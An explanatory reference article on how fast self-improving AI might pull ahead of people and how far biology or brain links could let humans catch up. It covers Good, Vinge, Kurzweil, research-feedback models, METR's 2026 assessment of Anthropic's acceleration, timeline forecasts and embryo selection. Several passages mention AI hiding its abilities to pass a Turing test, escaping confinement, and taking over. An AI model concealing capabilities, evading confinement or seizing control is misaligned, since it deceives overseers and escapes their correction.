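# Self-improving superintelligent AI and the gap before humans can match it

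## What is the gap between superintelligent AI and enhanced humans?

The gap between superintelligent AI and enhanced humans is a hypothetical future period that would begin when AI systems far exceed the best human minds and end when people reach a comparable level through biological or technological enhancement. Writers disagree about whether either event will happen.

The best-known timetable for both comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has written books about the future of computing since 1990. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), expects a machine to pass a strict Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse by text with the machine and with people cannot tell which is which. He thinks such a machine would have to hide its abilities to pass, since it would already go far beyond the best humans in most fields. The publisher's summary of the book has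 AI becoming superintelligent during the 2030s. People follow later. Kurzweil puts the first links between the human neocortex and the cloud in the 2030s, and by 2045 he expects these links to have expanded human intelligence "millions-fold", the event he calls the Singularity. (The publisher's summary is vaguer, and dates the connection itself to 2045.)

Kurzweil's timetable therefore has a gap, and its length depends on which events one counts. It is sixteen years from the machine of 2029 to the full merger of 2045, but it could be almost nothing if superintelligence and the first brain link both arrive in the late 2030s. The order matters more than the dates, because Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to help engineer the brain-computer interfaces (devices that carry signals between a brain and a computer) that people will then use to catch up. He does not treat the wait as a serious problem,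 and writes that people will enhance their cognition "quickly enough to adapt" during the transition.

Kurzweil's forecast for human enhancement has hardly changed in more than a decade. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he predicted that devices the size of blood cells would connect brains to the cloud in the 2030s. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports that he gave the same decade in an October 2025 lecture, but for devices the size of molecules. He has been more flexible about AI, telling the radio programme Science Friday that he was keeping 2045 for the Singularity but that AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029. If he is right about both, AI will arrive early but human enhancement will not, so the gap will be longer.

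Almost all of this is forecast, including the date of superintelligence and the devices in the capillaries. Kurzweil's measured evidence is the price of computing. By his figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the book as in 2005, which fits a doubling every sixteen months.

### The basic terms

AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". As IEEE's *Hyper Intelligence* explains, the words "virtually all" exclude systems that outperform people only at a limited set of tasks, so a chess program does not qualify. AISafety.info adds that a human with enough technological augmentation could also be superintelligent.

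Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which then do the same. When the process speeds up so that years of progress take months or less, it becomes an intelligence explosion. The gap between superintelligent AI and enhanced humans depends mostly on this pace. Some writers use "intelligence explosion" more loosely. For Muehlhauser (2012), it requires "merely" that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, with no condition on pace.

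Human enhancement means raising human mental ability above its natural range by biological or technical means. A smartphone doesn't count here, because it gives its owner access to answers without changing what the owner can understand or judge. Kurzweil calls it a brain extender in the Fortune interview, and in a sense it is one. But if access to answers counted as enhancement, the gap would close as soon as anyone could ask a superintelligent AI a question, and that is plainly not the gap people worry about.

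Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. It is a separate matter from capability. An AI could be far ahead of people and aligned, or far ahead and not, and while the gap itself is a difference in ability, how dangerous it would be depends heavily on alignment. (Some would say entirely.)

### The fixed gap and the moving gap

The phrase "until people reach a comparable level" is ambiguous, because AI would presumably keep improving while people caught up. Suppose that AI first becomes superintelligent in 2035. The fixed gap lasts until people reach the level AI had in 2035. The moving gap lasts until people match the AI that exists at the same time, which may never happen. Both terms are this reference's own.

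Two growth curves show how much the answers can differ. Both measure ability on a single scale, where the best unenhanced human mind is 1. No such scale exists and the numbers are invented, so only the shape of the result matters. AI starts at 16 and doubles every two and a half years. Human ability starts at 1 and, with enhancement, doubles every five years.

| Years after superintelligence arrives | AI | Enhanced humans | AI's lead |
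|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 | 16 times |
| 5 | 64 | 2 | 32 times |
| 10 | 256 | 4 | 64 times |
| 15 | 1,024 | 8 | 128 times |
| 20 | 4,096 | 16 | 256 times |

In year 20, people reach 16, the level AI had at the start, and the fixed gap closes. Enhancement has worked by any ordinary standard, but people are further behind than ever, with AI now 256 times ahead of them, compared with 16 times at the start.

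If AI starts S times ahead and human ability doubles every h years, the fixed gap lasts h × log₂ S years, however fast AI improves. The moving gap does depend on the speed of AI. If AI doubles every a years, the moving gap closes only when h is smaller than a, that is, when people improve faster than AI does, and it then lasts a/(a − h) times as long as the fixed gap. If human ability in the example doubles every fifteen months instead, the fixed gap shrinks to five years and the moving gap to ten. As the human rate falls back towards the AI rate, the moving gap grows without limit.

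Which gap matters depends on why people want to catch up. People who had closed only the fixed gap could perhaps understand the first superintelligent system, and might work out in hindsight what it had done. To check what the AI of their own day was doing, they would also need to close the moving gap, or at least narrow it.

Kurzweil gives a crude comparison of rates. He writes that evolution added roughly one cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, while computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. At those rates, from 2030 to 2045 computing power per dollar would multiply by about 2,400, and the brain would grow by about 0.00015 of a cubic inch. Neither quantity is intelligence, but the comparison shows that without enhancement the human curve is effectively flat, so even the fixed gap never closes.

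Kurzweil's "millions-fold" figure compares the merged human of 2045 with the biological brain, a fixed starting point, so it leaves open how that person would compare with the best AI of 2045. Kurzweil considers this second comparison misplaced because he expects AI to be an extension of people by then and no longer a competitor. In his view, the two curves are not separate, because once most of a person's thinking runs on machines, the person improves as fast as the machines do.

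Merging with AI helps, but less than it may seem to. If a merged person can always command one per cent of what the best AI can do, the AI's lead stops growing but stays at a hundred times. Merging closes the moving gap only if that share approaches 100 per cent, or if the AI outside people's heads stops mattering.

The model also leaves out ceilings on performance. Even a superintelligence could not beat a competent adult at noughts and crosses, for example. If AI progress as a whole flattened out, the moving gap could eventually close, though very late.

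### Where the idea comes from

The British statistician I. J. Good described how the gap could open in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a research lecture at IBM (Good, 1959). He argued that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He said the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", a goal now called alignment.

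*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) turned this into the argument that later writers took up. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

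The proviso is short but important. Good nevertheless opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also thought, wrongly, that someone would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century. His argument ends with people left behind and includes no later step in which they catch up.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took that step, or something like it. According to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first wrote about the Singularity in print in 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. He gave a fuller statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. There he quoted Good's argument and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty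 years, and said he would be surprised if the event itself came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might become so intimate that their users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. He called the network and interface approach intelligence amplification, and thought it was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman minds than pure AI. He reasoned that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so building on human abilities should be easier than working out what humans are and then building a machine that is all of that.

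If Vinge was right about this, the gap might never open, because people would reach superhuman intelligence before AI or at the same time. In Kurzweil's sequence, superhuman AI comes first because it is needed to build the good interfaces. Vinge himself saw a difficulty with the most ambitious version. Tapping the optic nerve might carry about a megabit per second, but adding a fast connection on top of the brain's existing paths would be "vastly more intractable". He could only suggest experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes.

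Vinge had also hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was safer than building AI, but he could not. An early reader pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, and that a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign than one descended from predators. He was sure only that the amplification projects deserved consideration and might give people more options.

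What "a comparable level" means depends on whether the AI is what Vinge called weakly or strongly superhuman. A weakly superhuman mind is of human quality but runs much faster. If it ran a million times faster than the people confining it, it would get through ten years of thought in a little over five minutes, so Vinge did not believe they could keep it confined. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. Vinge suspected that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand subjective years might never arrive at a single human insight. People would therefore need mainly to think faster to match weakly superhuman AI, but speed alone would not be enough to match strongly superhuman AI.

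### Four views of the gap

Opinion on what will happen divides roughly four ways:

- The gap will be short, because people will merge with AI and improve along with it, as Kurzweil expects.
- The gap will be a dangerous interval of uncertain length, and people should plan for it before it begins.
- The gap will never close, because AI will go on improving faster than any enhanced human can.
- The gap will never open, because AI will not pull so far ahead of people in the first place.

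Vinge took the last of these seriously and described how it might happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, he wrote, the hardware of 1993 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Engineers would then fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. The world would have some very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence. He returned to the possibility in a 2007 talk, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?".

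Positions between the second view and the fourth differ mostly in how fast they expect AI to improve. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow case in which AI reaches the level of an average person and then takes fifty years to surpass the smartest people. During those years, some people could work with AI systems as equals, test and retest their programming, and build institutions around them. Superintelligence would still arrive, around 2190 in the example, but everyone would have seen it coming, and the people of 2070 would be far better placed to prepare than anyone alive now. In the FAQ's moderate case, AI passes from below human level to above it relatively quickly, which removes most of that time to prepare.

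## How fast could self-improving AI pull ahead of people?

How quickly AI moves from human level to far beyond it depends mostly on what happens when AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. Researchers at an AI company improve a model by thinking of a change to its design or training, coding it, testing it in a small experiment, and putting whatever worked into the next large training run. An existing model can do some of these jobs. The next model then comes sooner or turns out better, so it can do more of them, and the one after it comes sooner still. In practice this loop starts when a model first saves its makers some time, which is earlier than in Good's 1965 argument, where it starts with a machine that already designs machines better than people can.

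In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the speed of the loop as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the optimisation power. Bostrom calls the point at which the system begins to supply most of it the crossover. After that, every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort available for the next gain. This doesn't guarantee an explosion, because if the easy improvements run out quickly enough, recalcitrance rises faster than optimisation power and progress slows.

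### When the loop speeds up and when it slows

Nobody can calculate a date from Bostrom's ratio, because neither quantity has a unit. A simple formula of the kind economists use for research in general is more definite:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · R^λ

Here S is the quality of AI software, R is research effort, and dS/dt is the rate at which quality rises. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly that rate depends on effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is lower, the pace less than doubles because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size doubles its software's quality at regular intervals. If β is 1, the same team adds the same amount of quality every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

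While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, software that is twice as good provides roughly twice the research effort, so R is proportional to S. The formula then becomes dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β+λ), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if λ/β is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling always takes one year.

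| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 times as long | the same | 1.15 times as long |
| Fifth doubling | 7 months | 1 year | 21 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| All ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

A λ of 1.2 simplifies the arithmetic but is unrealistic, since doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. However, a loop with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4 follows exactly the same schedule, so a loop can accelerate without an implausible λ.

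In the earlier example, AI starts sixteen times ahead and enhanced humans double their ability every five years. If AI's first doubling takes two and a half years and each later one takes 1.15 times as long as the last, AI's lead peaks at about fifty times around year 20, then shrinks. After about 85 years, people catch up with the AI of that time, provided they can keep doubling for that long. If each doubling instead takes 0.87 times as long as the last, the formula gives AI infinite ability in a little over nineteen years, before people have reached even the level where AI started. Some physical limit would have to stop the process before then, but nobody knows how high that limit is.

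The biggest complication is computing power. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and better software doesn't produce more chips, at least not quickly. Suppose, using invented weights, that R = labour^0.7 × computing power^0.3. If AI does all the labour and the supply of chips stays fixed, the effective λ in the accelerating example falls from 1.2 to 0.84, and the loop slows down instead. People who expect a "software-only singularity", an explosion that needs no additional chips, assume that λ/β stays above 1 even after this reduction.

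The supply of chips isn't fixed, because AI companies spend their revenue on more of them. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes this as a flywheel. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he estimates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in the first part of 2026. Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate rises even if neither company speeds up.

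It is an open question whether the ratio λ/β is above or below 1, that is, whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. In July 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a commentary by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a new paper about this question.

### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grades its AI research on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the measured work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It had not reached AL5 in any area.

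OpenAI uses a different scale. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a safety document accompanying the new model, on 17 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in his AI newsletter, thezvi: GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has deployed externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework set that threshold at the equivalent of giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is far short of a model that could run the research by itself.

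Neither measure shows how much faster the research goes. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These figures came partly from informal Slack polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and question framing, and pointed to earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

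Even an accurate figure for individuals would overstate the effect on the company, because some steps in a project don't get any faster. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work on a project twelve times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project finishes in about half the time. Making that 55 per cent instantaneous would only reduce the total to 45 per cent of the original time.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this increase, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. In every model, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with him, and his assumption is a large one because AI can easily produce a lot of wordy code.

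### What METR found at Anthropic

METR then made the first serious outside attempt to find out whether any of this makes the models themselves improve faster. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. According to the report, as quoted by Mowshowitz on thezvi, its sources included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

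METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks is now roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

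METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but warned that this number is very uncertain. It also thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80 per cent doesn't apply to the whole year. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions and noted its finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

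The 1.9 is uncertain for several reasons. The index contains only tasks whose answers a program can check, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. The estimate also depends heavily on models that nobody outside the company can test. An earlier calculation, in the document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, gave 1.7, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and that the rate did not otherwise change.

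METR also saw possible errors in the opposite direction. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, lists signs that some growth rates had risen again very recently and evidence that the index has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

The most serious limit is that the public has to take much of this on trust. The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That worry is fair, though he admitted that withholding the details also suits the company commercially. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid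 slowdown calls* reports that even METR's team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with non-public data, and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". On 5 November, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and where it stands under that policy.

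METR found signs of a large increase in research effort, R. This is expected when a company first hands a lot of work to AI, whatever the value of λ/β. Even if the ratio is below 1, the pace rises for a while as AI takes over more of the jobs, then falls as improvements get harder to find. Finding out whether the ratio is below 1 would require measuring the pace after AI had taken over nearly all the research, and no company has reached that point. The result also doesn't show what would happen on a fixed supply of chips, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and compute could still have been growing at its ordinary rate.

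Twice the old pace is also well short of an intelligence explosion. Making two years of progress in two months, for instance, would require twelve times the old pace. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion.

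### Forecasts since the report

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's members then moved to later dates, before beginning to return to earlier ones. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

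METR's report changed their forecasts much more. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work and outperform top experts at virtually every task. That milestone is close to superintelligence as defined here, so on this forecast the gap could open within about a year.

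They reached the date for the AI researcher by several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to work on) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI multiplies their labour | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the automation of its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up that comes with each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
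| Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only singularity | During 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks, because most of the new evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, over about a year. If its acceleration proves temporary, most of the dates will slip together. The February 2027 date has another weakness. METR's figures imply, by the group's calculation, that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by November. The date is based only on the runs that match, so it depends on the outcomes that the model's makers had considered least likely. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached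 no strong conclusion.

Still, the surprise is itself evidence, because people who had thought hard about the question expected much less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times is also a bigger effect than increasing research labour by the same factor. If the pace of progress rises only with the square root of research labour, for instance, AI must have multiplied that labour by nearly three.

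Lifland and colleagues describe the AI-driven acceleration as five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) in February put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later revised this to 75 per cent. These findings are compatible because a company's models can be less capable than the scenario predicted and still contribute more to research than it predicted.

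Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, discussed the report in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to thezvi's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks that very rapid progress is coming very soon, that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that companies should pause until alignment and security are much better. This is about the shortest timetable from anyone prominent, but it is for a potential takeover, which might not require an AI that exceeds people at everything.

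Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, "but not so far under". He thinks some people are overreacting, largely because they should have revised their views months earlier, based on what the companies were already telling them. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

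Anthropic may not be a representative company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a response to the new forecasts, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

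Some of the field's overall acceleration has a cause that may not repeat. In April 2026, well before METR's assessment, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A better method speeds up progress even if AI contributes nothing to research. This could happen again, and AI might make it happen more often, but a trend line that spans such a change is a poor guide to the strength of the feedback loop.

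*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports figures from OpenAI. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is less than 1.2 times the second, though the two periods overlap, which would hide some of any recent acceleration. OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their AI coding agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If sixty people with agents are as productive as a hundred without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. That is much less than the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls, and probably more believable, because the question asked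 people what they would give up.

The OpenAI staff also gave people most of the credit for the main ideas behind the company's latest models, and most still thought they had better judgement than the AI about what to try. One specialist doubted this advantage would last long. If this judgement, or research taste, limits progress, then AI that does everything else will speed up research a good deal, but it won't be able to run the whole process of improving itself until it has taste as well.

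AI labour also uses computing power that might otherwise go to experiments. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth of users spent around $23,000 a day. Prices per task may fall, but for now AI research effort at OpenAI is growing partly because the company is spending more on it. In the simple model, all of the extra effort comes from better software.

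Naam's main argument concerns the length of tasks AI can handle. METR rates models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. At 80 per cent success, this horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Naam calculates that on real work inside AI companies, the horizon at 80 per cent success is only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the capability index are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times for OpenAI. He attributes this to benchmark tasks being tidier than ordinary research, because a program has to mark each answer right or wrong.

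Naam is surely right that benchmark horizons exaggerate what AI can do unsupervised, and METR has acknowledged much of the problem. But his figure depends heavily on the choice of 80 per cent. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher many hours if the failures are easy to spot. An agent that works alone must be much more reliable, because if each of ten steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, all ten succeed only about 11 per cent of the time. So Naam's evidence is stronger against AI running the research by itself in 2027 than against the speed-up METR reported, which came mainly from AI assisting people.

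Even a 33-fold shortfall might not cause a long delay, because it amounts to only about five doublings. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months. At that rate, AI would make up the shortfall in less than two years. If the horizon on real tasks doubles only once a year, it would take about five years. Naam contends that real-world growth is much slower than the forecasts assume, but his comparison of growth rates at OpenAI covers only June to October 2026, too short a period to show which rate will last.

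## How much could biology raise human intelligence, and how soon?

If AI outperforms top experts at virtually every task before 2028, as Lifland and colleagues think it may, biology won't have changed human intelligence much by then. Biological enhancement could still matter if AI takes decades longer than they expect, or if people survive being surpassed by AI and then try to catch up.

Researchers usually measure gains from biological enhancement in IQ points. Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, is 15. About one person in 740 scores above 145. Because IQ ranks people against each other, someone who outranked everyone alive would score about 195, and it's unclear what a higher score would mean. IQ is therefore a poor measure of the distance to superintelligence, but it does show how much each method might raise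 human intelligence.

### Drugs and training

Drugs that improve thinking mostly do so by changing brain chemistry for a few hours. Stimulants keep a tired person alert but don't let them grasp ideas that were beyond them when rested. According to *SRG 4*, the notes for a 2014 reading group on *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought such drugs probably weren't very promising. The most hopeful figure in the notes comes from the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, who would not have been surprised if creatine, a common food supplement, raised ordinary people's IQ by three points.

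People who train on a memory game get better at the game, but the improvement carries over only weakly to anything else.

The larger gains on record come from better conditions in childhood. Average test scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, and researchers still argue about how much of the rise came from nutrition, smaller families or less lead in the air. In the discussion below the notes, one reader estimated that correcting iodine deficiency adds three or four points on average. These measures prevent damage, so they help more people reach their natural potential but don't raise anyone beyond it.

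### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo and a laboratory reads their DNA. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. An embryo's polygenic score is the sum of the estimated effects of its variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score, and the clinic implants it.

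The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is:

gain = E[max of n] × 15 × √(R²/2)

R² is the share of the variation in test scores that the polygenic score explains. Across the population, predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 15 × √R². *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that only half of a population's genetic variance lies between siblings, so for embryos from the same parents, R² is halved before taking the square root. E[max of n] is how many standard deviations above the average the best of n random draws is expected to be, which is 1.54 for ten draws.

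With an R² of 0.10, predicted IQs among the embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. For ten embryos, multiplying this by 1.54 gives a gain of about 5 points. Each additional embryo adds less. Choosing the best of five embryos adds about 4 points, the best of a hundred about 8, and the best of a thousand about 11.

The formula should use the R² measured among siblings. A score developed on unrelated people also reflects the wealth, schooling and neighbourhoods that go along with certain genes, and embryos of the same couple don't differ in any of these. Emily Merchant, a critic quoted by UC Davis, says that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings. Using the larger number would overstate the gain by about 70 per cent.

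The best-known estimate is much higher than 5 points. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points, and concluded that selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces the 11.5-point figure, which comes from a simulation of ten million couples in which the standard deviation among a couple's embryos is 7.5 points. In the formula, that standard deviation corresponds to an R² of 0.5, so the estimate in effect assumes a nearly ideal predictor, which did not exist in 2014 and still does not.

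Most of the disagreement between later estimates also comes down to R²:

| Estimate for the best of ten | What it assumes | R² in the formula | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | A nearly ideal predictor | 0.50 | 11.5 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | A score that captures every common variant | 0.33 | 9 |
| A recent commercial score | The company's own results, corrected for test error | 0.20 | 7 |
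| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | The most that sibling data allow | 0.14 | 6 |
| Carmi and colleagues, in Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* | The scores available in 2019 | About 0.03 | 3 |

The commercial score is the most important of these for anyone choosing an embryo today. The company's researchers tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British medical database, and on a smaller group of American children. The British test has only 13 questions, and a person's result can vary a lot between sittings. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that the score correlates at about 0.45 with underlying ability within families (an R² of 0.20). But they would not publish how they build the score, so nobody outside the company can check its accuracy. One of the paper's three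 reviewers wanted it rejected unless they published the method.

A gain of 7 points is compatible with the 6-point ceiling in the table, because that ceiling is based on tests that also have errors. If those tests were as unreliable as the British one, correcting for it would raise the ceiling to about 8 points.

All these numbers assume ten healthy embryos and a baby from the best one. A typical IVF patient has about five, and the best may fail to survive freezing or to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses for two groups of real patients, using the best score available in 2016. The theoretical gain of about 3 points fell to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. With the newer score, similar patients would gain one or two points after the same losses.

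An average gain of even 7 IQ points would matter if every child had it, because it would more than quadruple the number of people above 145. That won't happen soon, since few parents use IVF. Even with a better genetic score, embryo selection can only pick a child whom the same parents could have conceived naturally, so it makes able people more common without producing anyone outside the natural human range. A society with many more first-rate scientists would get more done, but this would close only a little of the gap with superintelligent AI.

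### What companies sell and what the law allows

Several companies already sell genetic scores for embryos. Nucleus Genomics, an American company, offers to test up to 20 embryos for hundreds of traits, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. The article disputes that anyone has a definitive set of genetic markers for intelligence. Researchers who judged such scores by the standards for any medical screening test found the predictions extremely uncertain, with a benefit of perhaps a few IQ points, according to the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?*.

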